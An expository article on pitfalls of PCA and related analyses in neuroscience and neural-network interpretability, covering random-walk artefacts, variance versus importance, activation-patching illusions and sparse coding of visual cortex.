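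### Training trajectories in machine learning

To see how an artificial network changes during learning, researchers can treat all its weights at each training step as a vector and apply PCA to the sequence of vectors, a method Lorch introduced in 2016. In 2018, Li and colleagues noted that most of the variance lay in the first two components, but a random walk would also put 76% there.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps and recorded the weights at 1,500 consecutive steps near the beginning, middle and end. PCA on so many weights was impractical, so they first projected them at random into 30,000 dimensions. The paths along the principal components and the spectrum looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component had more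 variance than a random walk's would. They concluded from this excess variance that the weights move in a fairly consistent direction over long stretches of training. The curves alone would not support that conclusion, because a random walk also produces them.

*The purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post, considers the same concern for activity that moves through the layers of networks with a residual stream. If the path across layers looks like a random walk, the plot doesn't show a pattern in the processing. Fernando and Guitchounts's curved paths through Llama have far fewer points than dimensions, so the random-walk result applies to them. The similarity of the paths for different passages does show that the passages share some updates, but the curvature is weaker evidence of structured processing.

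A bend in such a path sometimes marks a real change. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next output in a sequence of input-output pairs, where a hidden set of coefficients related each input to its output. Each sequence's set came from a fixed list of M sets. A network could memorise the list or use ridge regression, a standard statistical formula that also works for coefficients not on the list.

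The researchers trained 24 networks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 and one network with unlimited variety. They tracked the networks' predictions instead of their weights. At each of 2,203 points in training, they combined a network's 16 predictions for each of 512 sequences into a single vector. They then ran one PCA on the vectors from all the networks. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. For intermediate values of M, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards the memorised solution.

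Carroll and colleagues warn that such turning points could be Lissajous artefacts, so they compared them with a measure that did not use PCA, the networks' error on sequences with new coefficients. This error should be lowest when a network is closest to ridge regression. It reached its minimum after 9,200 training steps for M = 64 and after 14,700 for M = 128, which coincided with the turning points of the second component. The differences between networks also support their interpretation, because an artefact of smoothness alone would not explain why the paths depend on M as they do. At low M the paths went directly to the memorised solution, and at high M they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

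Their first component followed the networks' error on the sequences used for PCA, and the researchers interpret it as a measure of how far training had progressed. Sampling the networks at evenly spaced training steps gave noticeably different curves from sampling at logarithmically spaced steps, which covers early training more densely.

### A helix of proton and neutron numbers

Any ordered list, whether of time points or integers, can produce phantom oscillations if neighbouring items have similar vectors. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together. The inputs were the numbers of protons and neutrons, and the network learned a vector for each possible number. Projected onto the first three principal components, these vectors formed a helix.

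The researchers offered two arguments that the helix was not an artefact. The weaker one is that the network kept most of its accuracy when they retained only a few components and set the rest to zero. But phantom components also account for most of the variance, so retaining them would roughly preserve the original vectors and therefore much of the network's accuracy.

Their comparison of the shapes is more convincing. In phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. But one of the leading components for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. This is the fastest alternation possible in a list of integers, so it would explain the least variance if the components came only from smoothness, as in the four-moment loop. The even–odd pattern also has a physical explanation, since protons and neutrons tend to form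 pairs, which affects a nucleus's energy.

Kitouni and colleagues tested the helix further by changing its shape. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, while widening it sharpened the curves of predicted energy. They also trained networks on one property at a time and found the helix only in those that predicted binding energy. The integers had the same order in every network, so their order alone cannot explain the helix.

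### Controls that separate artefacts from structure

Changing the length of the analysis window is a simple way to check whether an oscillation is genuine. The first principal component of a random walk completes half a cycle in any window, so its period is two seconds in a one-second window and four seconds in a two-second window. A genuine 5 Hz oscillation stays at 5 Hz and should also appear as a peak in the frequency spectrum of the original recordings.

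Surrogate data provide a more general test, but they have to preserve the property that might cause the artefact. Shuffling the time points destroys smoothness, so almost any smooth recording will look unusual compared with shuffled data. To make better surrogates, the analyst can break each neuron's activity into sine waves, randomise their phases and add them up again, which preserves the neuron's autocorrelation. The surrogates then go through every step of the original analysis, including smoothing and averaging. To test for rotations beyond those that a fixed firing order would produce, the surrogates would also need to preserve the delays between neurons.

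Timing errors require different controls. Simultaneous recording removes the shifts that come from pooling sessions, so any remaining delays between neurons are more likely to be real. When trials vary in length, the analyst can also align them in more than one way and compare the results. The rats in two of Kobak and colleagues' datasets moved at their own pace, so the researchers stretched each trial to line up five events, such as entering the odour port and receiving the reward. They then repeated the analysis without stretching, by joining short segments that ran from 450 milliseconds before each event to 450 milliseconds after it, and found similar components. The stretching therefore probably did not create them, though neither method corrects for variation in the timing of the animal's internal decision.

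For artificial networks, *The purposeful drunkard* recommends roughly counting degrees of freedom before trusting a PCA plot. If there are far fewer points than dimensions, a random walk with the same number of points is an easy comparison. Researchers can also check a turning point against a measurement made without PCA, as in the regression study. Or they can alter the proposed shape and see whether the network's output changes as predicted, as in the nuclear-physics study.

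## Why variance is a poor guide to importance

A principal component's share of the variance does not show how much the system relies on it, even when the component is not an artefact of smooth data. Many analysts assume that it does. An analyst who keeps only the components that explain 90% of the variance treats the rest as unimportant. Someone who judges a model of the brain by the share of neural variance it predicts makes the same assumption.

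How much a direction matters also depends on what the next stage does with it. Suppose a later stage computes y = w·x. Principal components are uncorrelated, so the variance of y is

(w·d₁)²λ₁ + (w·d₂)²λ₂ + …

PCA measures the variance λₖ along each axis dₖ but ignores the readout weight w·dₖ. If the two axes have variances of 100 and 1 and readout weights of 0.1 and 3, the first component accounts for 99% of the variance in the activity but only 10% of the variance in the output.

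### An easy feature and a hard one

Training can produce this kind of mismatch. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer perceptron to compute two features of a list of 32 binary values, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, so changing any one of them changed the answer. The other 27 inputs were noise. The network learned to compute both features perfectly on inputs it had not seen.

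The researchers then regressed the activations in the last hidden layer on each feature's value and calculated the share of the total variance each regression explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the experiment for neuroscientists, reports a share of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. The network's last step is a linear readout for both features, so the tenfold difference does not reflect different roles in the output.

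A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. Training it on additional easy features moved the hard feature into even later components.

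Lampinen and colleagues found two causes, one of which is the order in which the network learns the features. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance along it kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it.

The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of a and b is true from the signals "a or b" and "a and b", or from "a without b" and "b without a". The first pair cannot distinguish a alone from b alone, and the second cannot distinguish both from neither, so neither pair can be converted into the other. A regression on the final answer misses much of the variance in these intermediate signals. To include it, the researchers regressed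 the activations on all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also received less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, and transformers generally gave less variance to features they output later in a sequence. A feature's share of the variance isn't a reliable measure of its complexity either, because the bias does not always favour the easier feature. Networks trained with the common optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. Some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour,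 although colour was easier to learn.

To check that the network used these representations, the researchers calculated the difference between the activity predicted with a feature present and with it absent. They then added multiples of this difference to the last hidden layer. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature required a smaller change, so the output was more sensitive to the direction with less variance.

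### Comparisons between systems

The same bias affects comparisons between networks, or between a network and a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common method for such comparisons, measures the distance between a system's activity vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with those from another system. A feature contributes to the average squared distance in proportion to its variance, so in the network above, the easy feature contributes about ten times as much as the hard one.

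In these comparisons, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard features could even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Two networks can therefore look similar because they share an easy feature, or look different even though they compute the same function.

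Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this bias might help explain why very different AI models match brain recordings about equally well. The bias also complicates the noise ceiling, an upper limit that researchers often set by predicting one person's or animal's brain activity from another's. If two brains compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, neither brain's activity predicts that part of the other's, and the analysis counts it as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature. No one has yet shown that brains have the same bias. Brains learn by different rules than AI models and have to save energy, which may change how they divide variance among features.

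### Simplified models on new data

Discarding low-variance directions may not be safe, even if the simplified network still gives the right answers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on two-layer transformers trained to complete sequences of nested brackets. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions.

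The researchers used singular value decomposition, the calculation that underlies PCA, to project the 32-dimensional queries and keys onto their leading directions. When they kept four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. An eight-dimensional version also failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original completed correctly.

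The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost some of the detail that distinguishes one depth from another. The coarse information was enough for the familiar sequences. Part of the problem may be that the researchers fitted the directions to familiar data, which did not include greater depths. Lampinen and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the harder cases depend on complex features with little variance, which an analyst loses first when keeping only the top components.

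Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to its highest-scoring position, the modified network slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested sequences. That change didn't involve PCA, so for other kinds of simplification too, matching the original's behaviour on familiar data is weak evidence that the simplified network is faithful to it.

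The researchers repeated the test on larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions. For words that had appeared earlier in the same function, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other programming languages. This head seemed to copy earlier text, which requires precise attention. The gap between Java and other languages was smaller for spaces and keywords. Agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting than in training.

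More recently, in *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) removed low-variance directions from the residual stream itself by projecting GPT-2's activity in blocks 3 to 8 onto its leading principal components. Salfati then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
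| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Losing about 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati explains this by defining importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, and reports that sensitivity was about the same in every direction. But that alone would make importance as concentrated as variance, so keeping only the leading directions would do little harm. Massive activations are a more likely reason. Delisle and Tan found that these activations put about 97% of GPT-2's variance along PC1, so a small loss in the total can be a much larger share of the variance outside PC1. Learned dictionaries have the same problem. One explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

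### Activity in motor cortex without movement

Activity in motor cortex can change considerably without activating the muscles. *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017) describes an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues in which monkeys saw a target but had to wait for a signal before reaching for it. During the delay, activity in premotor and primary motor cortex changed over time and differed between reach directions, although the muscles did not respond. The usual explanation had been that preparatory activity is a version of movement activity too weak to reach a threshold.

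Kaufman and colleagues proposed that the changes cancel out. If muscle activity is m = Wx, any change v for which Wv = 0 does not affect the muscles. Such changes form the null space of W, and neuroscientists call activity within it output-null. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one neuron speeds up by 10 spikes per second and the other slows down by 10, the muscle's input does not change. PCA would find a large component along (1, −1), although the muscle does not respond to it.

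Lebedev objects that this account seems to contradict some earlier results, and there are other explanations for why preparatory activity doesn't cause movement. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes a gate in the brainstem that blocks rapid eye movements until it is time to make them. For reaching, *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* notes that a rare type of inhibitory neuron could act as a gate and have been missed in the recordings. The explanations can also be combined. In the circuit model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity is slightly outside the null space at first and eventually enters it. The early activity would make the hand drift unless a gate held it still or the model included a penalty for early movement.

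Researchers usually have to estimate which directions drive movement. For example, *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* defined them as the directions whose activity best matched that of the brainstem and premotor nuclei that drive licking. A brain–computer interface removes the need for this estimate because the experimenter chooses how neural activity moves a cursor. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, population activity occupied about ten dimensions, and eight of them had no effect on the cursor.

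Output-null activity may still matter for other purposes. If preparation sets the starting state for a movement, as Churchland and colleagues proposed, activity that has no effect on the muscles now can affect them half a second later. The importance of a direction therefore depends on which output the researcher is considering and when that output occurs.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists can't check their analyses of a brain against a known correct answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each switch from off to on as a spike.

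Non-negative matrix factorisation reduced the transistors' activity during *Space Invaders* to six components, which the researchers compared with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two components closely followed the two phases of the clock that keeps the chip's operations in step, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Neuroscientists often interpret such a match as evidence that a brain area processes the variable. These components corresponded to real signals, and the chip could not run without its clock, but the components revealed almost nothing about how the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and does arithmetic.

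Studying single transistors was no more informative. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the examples shown was directly involved in setting it. Removing transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Other transistors were necessary for only one game, but they were not specialized for that game, since each transistor is part of a simple general-purpose circuit such as an adder.

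Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting up three games exercises only a small part of what the chip can do, and that they used a linear factorisation even though transistors are nonlinear. Processors also differ from brains in many ways, but most of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small, deterministic and built from one type of transistor.

### Intervention as a check

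Lampinen and colleagues adopt a common answer to these problems. They count a pattern of activity as representing a feature if researchers can reliably decode the feature from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. Both features in their network meet this standard, despite their unequal variance.

But researchers can only test the patterns they have found, often with PCA or regression. Testing the easy feature would confirm that it matters without revealing the hard one. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the behaviour, making the tested pattern appear to be the only cause. Some systems can even use information that no simple decoder would find. Homomorphic encryption, an extreme example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, though it is too slow for many practical uses.

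An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one input into its processing of another. The paper illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the hidden activity is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on the first unit, the second is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

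Now suppose the network is processing the input 1 and a researcher copies in the activity for the input 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activity vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The size of the patch depends on how much the first unit differs between the inputs, but the patch changes the output through the second unit, which is normally silent.

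Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. They patched activity between sentences that mentioned the two names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
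|---|---|
| Whole perceptron layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% |

Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect in the perceptron layer but little of it in the residual stream, where other experiments also supported the learned direction. The same check eliminates the effect in the toy example, because without the first unit the direction becomes (0, 1, 0), along which the two inputs do not differ. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues have disputed how common such cases are in practice.

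The learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect on the output. In the toy network, the effects along (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) are 4, 4 and −4, which add up to the total of 4.

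Training can favour such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, which learns the direction to patch, usually with an objective that rewards ever larger effects. In a small language model used to judge film reviews, patching the learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state. But this comparison alone would miss the misleading direction in the toy network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

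Another warning sign is activity that the network would not normally produce, such as the value of 2 in the toy network's silent unit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention all pushed activity outside its natural range. This is harmless for many purposes if the change does not affect later layers, just as output-null activity does not affect muscles, but it can mislead if the change activates a hidden pathway. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity to the search kept its results closer to the natural range without reducing accuracy. But the penalty applies to both harmless and harmful departures, so it does not single out those that activate hidden pathways.

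Even an intervention that keeps activity natural may not show what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song area disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same area recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect does not isolate the area's own function. Removing an attention head from a language model can instead understate the head's importance, because later components sometimes compensate. The paper recommends stating in advance which operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

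## Sparse coding, from natural images to the visual cortex

Some directions leave no trace in the variance at all. Take three vectors of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Suppose every activity vector is a positive multiple of one of these three, and all three occur equally often. The data then lie on three rays from the origin. Their mean is zero, and if the squared strengths average 1, the covariance matrix is [[½, 0], [0, ½]]. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA does not single one out, and its two orthogonal axes could not line up with all three rays.

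Sparse coding can recover all three. We use a dictionary of three atoms of length one and look for non-negative codes whose entries have the smallest possible sum. The entries of a code for x must add up to at least the length of x, and they equal that length only if every atom used points in the same direction as x. The total over the whole table is therefore smallest when one atom lies along each ray. Without the non-negativity constraint, −d₁ with a negative entry would work as well as d₁ with a positive one.

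### The objective and the algorithm

Real data are noisy, so sparse coding balances accuracy against sparseness. It minimises, over the whole table,

½‖x − Dz‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the price of activity in the code. The atoms must have bounded length, because otherwise doubling D and halving z would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

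- **Inferring z with D fixed.** Move z a little way down the slope of the error, to z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz), where η is the step size. Then apply soft thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by ηλ and sets it to zero if it would cross. In the non-negative version, negative entries also become zero. Repeat until z stops changing.
- **Updating D with the codes fixed.** Add a small multiple of (x − Dz)zᵀ, averaged over many activity vectors, and rescale the atoms to length one. This turns each active atom towards whatever the reconstruction missed.

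Inferring z for a fixed D is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Learning D and z together is not a convex problem, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

For example, let x = 2d₁ and λ = 0.2, with the three vectors above as atoms. Because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the codes (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) all reconstruct x exactly, and only the penalty distinguishes them. With η = ½ and z starting at zero, the first step gives ½Dᵀx = (1, −½, −½), and thresholding turns this into (0.9, 0, 0). The first entry rises to 1.35 and then 1.575 over the next two steps, and z converges to (1.8, 0, 0).

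The first entry is 1.8 rather than 2 because the penalty shrinks the code. Reducing the entry from 2 to 1.8 adds 0.02 to the error term but lowers the penalty by 0.04. The penalty always reduces the strength of an isolated feature by λ, stopping at zero, which matters most for weak features. A strength of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. Refitting the strengths of the active atoms without the penalty undoes the shrinkage, but it does not recover features that the threshold removed.

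### Economy of impulses

The idea behind the penalty came from neuroscience. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory pathways recode their input to reduce redundancy while losing little information. If a pathway needs to limit its impulses, the best code uses few impulses for common inputs and more for rare ones.

Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose that in 1,000 moments both inputs are silent 900 times, A fires alone 60 times, both fire 39 times, and B fires alone once. The inputs use 139 impulses. An economical code keeps both outputs silent when both inputs are silent, fires X for A alone, fires Y for A and B together, and fires both outputs only for the rare case of B alone. This code uses 101 impulses and loses no information. It also changes what the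 fibres represent, since X fires when A and B differ, a relation that neither input signals by itself.

Barlow also noted that the sensory areas of the cortex have far more cells than incoming fibres, and calculated that spreading the same information over more fibres reduces the total number of impulses. From this he speculated that a handful of active cells, or even one, might represent a whole scene, much as a writer can evoke one with a few words from a large vocabulary. Eleven years later, *Single Units and Sensation* made it a principle that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.

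A code can reduce redundancy without being sparse. It can remove the correlations between pairs of inputs, for example, but still leave more complicated regularities. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) recounts David Field's 1994 argument that natural images contain many such regularities, especially oriented edges. To exploit them, a unit should stay silent for most images and respond strongly when its preferred structure appears.

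Peter Földiák had shown in 1990 how a network could learn such a code. *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network* (2018) describes its architecture: every unit receives input from the senses and inhibits every other unit. If each unit should be active a fraction p of the time, learning follows three rules:

- When a unit is active, its input weights move towards the current input.
- Inhibition between two units grows if they are active together more often than p² of the time, the rate for independent units.
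- A unit's threshold rises if the unit is active too often and falls if it is active too rarely.

*自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (伊達, 2005) summarises for students a test in which a network of 16 units was shown images of 8 × 8 pixels made of horizontal and vertical lines. Each unit came to respond to one of the 16 possible lines, although the network saw the lines mostly in combination.

### Edges from natural images

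Natural images are a harder test, and neuroscientists already knew roughly what a good answer should look like. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, have receptive fields that are localised (covering a small part of the visual scene), oriented (favouring edges or bars at one angle) and bandpass (favouring detail of a certain size).

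PCA does not produce such fields. Olshausen and Field (1996) explain why in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*. The correlations between pairs of pixels determine how much contrast an image has at each spatial frequency, but not how the waves at different frequencies line up, and an edge exists only where those waves line up. To illustrate this, they took an image of squiggly lines and generated new images with the same statistics for every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart. The lines were missing from these images, but they reappeared in images that matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels.

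The principal components of natural image patches are therefore waves that extend across the whole patch. The leading ones look oriented only because they combine a few low frequencies. Scrambling the phases of the images destroys every edge but leaves the components looking the same. These waves are the two-dimensional form of PCA's phantom oscillations. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) makes a similar point about colour, where the covariance matrix misses most of the structure even though x has only three entries.

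Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 atoms in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, the better-known of their two 1996 papers. They used 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Low frequencies account for most of the variance in such scenes, so minimising squared error would favour them. Olshausen and Field therefore filtered the photographs to even out the frequencies. They started with random atoms and updated them after every 100 patches, and the dictionary stabilised after about 400,000 patches. The penalty on each entry of the code was log(1 + z²), where z is the scaled entry, but |z| gave similar results.

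Almost all the learned atoms were localised, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. They matched simple cells reasonably well but not exactly. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in cells, and their length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The codes had a kurtosis of 20, where a high value means that most values are near zero and a few are large. With the random atoms, the kurtosis had already been 7, because the penalty makes any code somewhat sparse.

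Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from a few single pixels, a few gratings, or overlapping wavelets. In each case, it learned the components they had used. The algorithm therefore does not produce edge detectors from just any input, and the edge-like atoms it learns from natural images reflect the structure of natural scenes.

#### The case for more atoms than dimensions

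This dictionary had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by a simple count, although the filtering had removed fine detail and reduced the number of useful dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined what would follow if V1 used an overcomplete code. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, cite estimates that V1 has at least 200 times as many neurons as inputs from the thalamus, which is an anatomical reason to consider such a code. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, give a statistical reason, arguing that overcomplete dictionaries can approximate the distribution of the data better.

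Atoms in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so they compete to represent the input. Suppose two atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 0). Linear filters matched to these atoms would give 1 and 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the sparse code is (0.8, 0), because the first atom accounts for most of the input and the remainder overlaps too little with the second to offset the sparsity penalty. The code is a nonlinear function of the input, although the reconstruction Dz is linear in the code. Olshausen and Field suggested that this competition could account for the mild nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

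### Faster and more exact algorithms

Engineers and statisticians were working on the same equation for other purposes, such as compressing signals and removing noise. The ideal code would have the fewest nonzero entries, but finding it by trying every combination would take far too long, because there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 atoms from 1,000.

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, builds the code greedily. It picks the atom with the largest dot product with x, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. For x = 2d₁, it finds (2, 0, 0) in one step, with no shrinkage. An early choice can be wrong, and the basic method does not revise the strengths of earlier atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the strengths of all chosen atoms after each step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies matching pursuit to the activations of artificial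 networks.

Basis pursuit, published by Chen, Donoho and Saunders in 1998, minimises the sum of the entries' absolute values, Σ|zᵢ|, rather than the number of nonzero entries, among all codes that reconstruct x exactly. Linear programming can solve this problem. In the three-vector example, the exact codes have the form (2 + c, c, c), and the sum is smallest at c = 0. Later work proved that basis pursuit finds the sparsest code whenever that code is sparse enough and the atoms do not overlap too much.

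Those methods take the dictionary as given. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, learns it one atom at a time. To update atom k, the algorithm selects only the activity vectors whose codes use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits the remainders, and replaces both the atom and its strengths. If two activity vectors use the atom and their remainders are (3, 1) and (6, 2), the new atom is (3, 1)/√10, with strengths of √10 and 2√10. This is PCA without subtracting the mean, applied only to the remainders. The algorithm then infers new codes and starts again. If every code had to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, K-SVD would reduce to k-means, the standard method for clustering data.

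Inferring codes by soft thresholding remained slow because each input can need hundreds of small steps. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun built a network that runs a fixed number of steps, and trained the matrices in those steps to reproduce the sparse codes that the slow method eventually reaches. A few learned steps came about as close to those codes as many more ordinary steps. When the code starts at zero, a single step is a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, which is the form of the encoder in many sparse autoencoders.

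### How sparse are responses in visual cortex?

Sparse coding reproduces the shape of simple cells' receptive fields, but this does not show that the cells' activity is sparse. Sparseness can mean that few neurons respond to any one image (population sparseness) or that each neuron responds to few images (lifetime sparseness). The two often occur together but do not have to. For example, if every neuron had a high resting rate and different images raised the rates of different neurons, the responses could be sparse in one sense but not the other.

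Tang and colleagues showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques and used calcium imaging to record neurons in a superficial layer of V1, 1,225 in one animal and 982 in the other. On average, an image drove fewer than 0.5% of the neurons above half of their own peak response. A decoder using the whole population identified the image correctly 54% of the time in one monkey and 38% in the other. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, its accuracy was 28% and 21%. Approaching the accuracy of the whole population required the strongest 30% to 40% of responses, so the weaker responses also carried information.

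The half-peak criterion makes neurons look more selective as the number of images grows, because a larger set is more likely to include one that evokes an unusually strong response. If a neuron's responses followed an exponential distribution, for example, only about 2% of 2,250 images would exceed half its peak. The measured 0.5% is sparser than that, but by much less than it would seem without this comparison.

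In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, Yoshida and Ohki (2020) instead counted statistically significant responses in mice. About 85% of V1 neurons responded to the set of 200 images, but only 2.5% responded to any given image. Each direction of a moving grating drove 12.5% of the neurons, so the sparseness depends partly on the stimulus. The researchers could roughly reconstruct an image from a small number of strongly responding neurons, and adding the rest made the reconstruction slightly worse. Weak responses did help in the monkey data, but that decoder had to pick the image from a list rather than reconstruct it.

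Electrode recordings suggest a less sparse code. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded spikes from 453 V1 neurons in two macaques and trained a deep network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to estimate responses to 1.2 million images. Lifetime sparseness varied continuously from neuron to neuron. Many neurons had a substantial resting firing rate, which some features raised and other, unrelated features lowered. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that the code in visual cortex is distributed rather than strongly sparse.

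Most of these responses were predictions, and in V1 the predicted skewness of a neuron's responses correlated only moderately (0.54) with the skewness measured on 75 test images. The recording methods may also explain part of the disagreement. Electrodes detect active cells more easily than silent ones, whereas the macaque imaging covered almost every neuron in one field of view, but in only one layer. Suppression below a neuron's resting rate is also harder to see in calcium signals than in spikes.

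Even finding very sparse responses would give the theory only limited support, because sparse responses can arise without an optimised dictionary. For example, Olshausen and Field's random atoms produced a kurtosis of 7.

### Receptive fields and circuits

The original model did not reproduce the full variety of simple-cell receptive fields, which includes small fields with no orientation and long, narrow ones. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, report that Rehn and Sommer had obtained this variety by penalising the number of active units instead of their total activity. The predicted fields therefore depend on which sparsity penalty the model uses.

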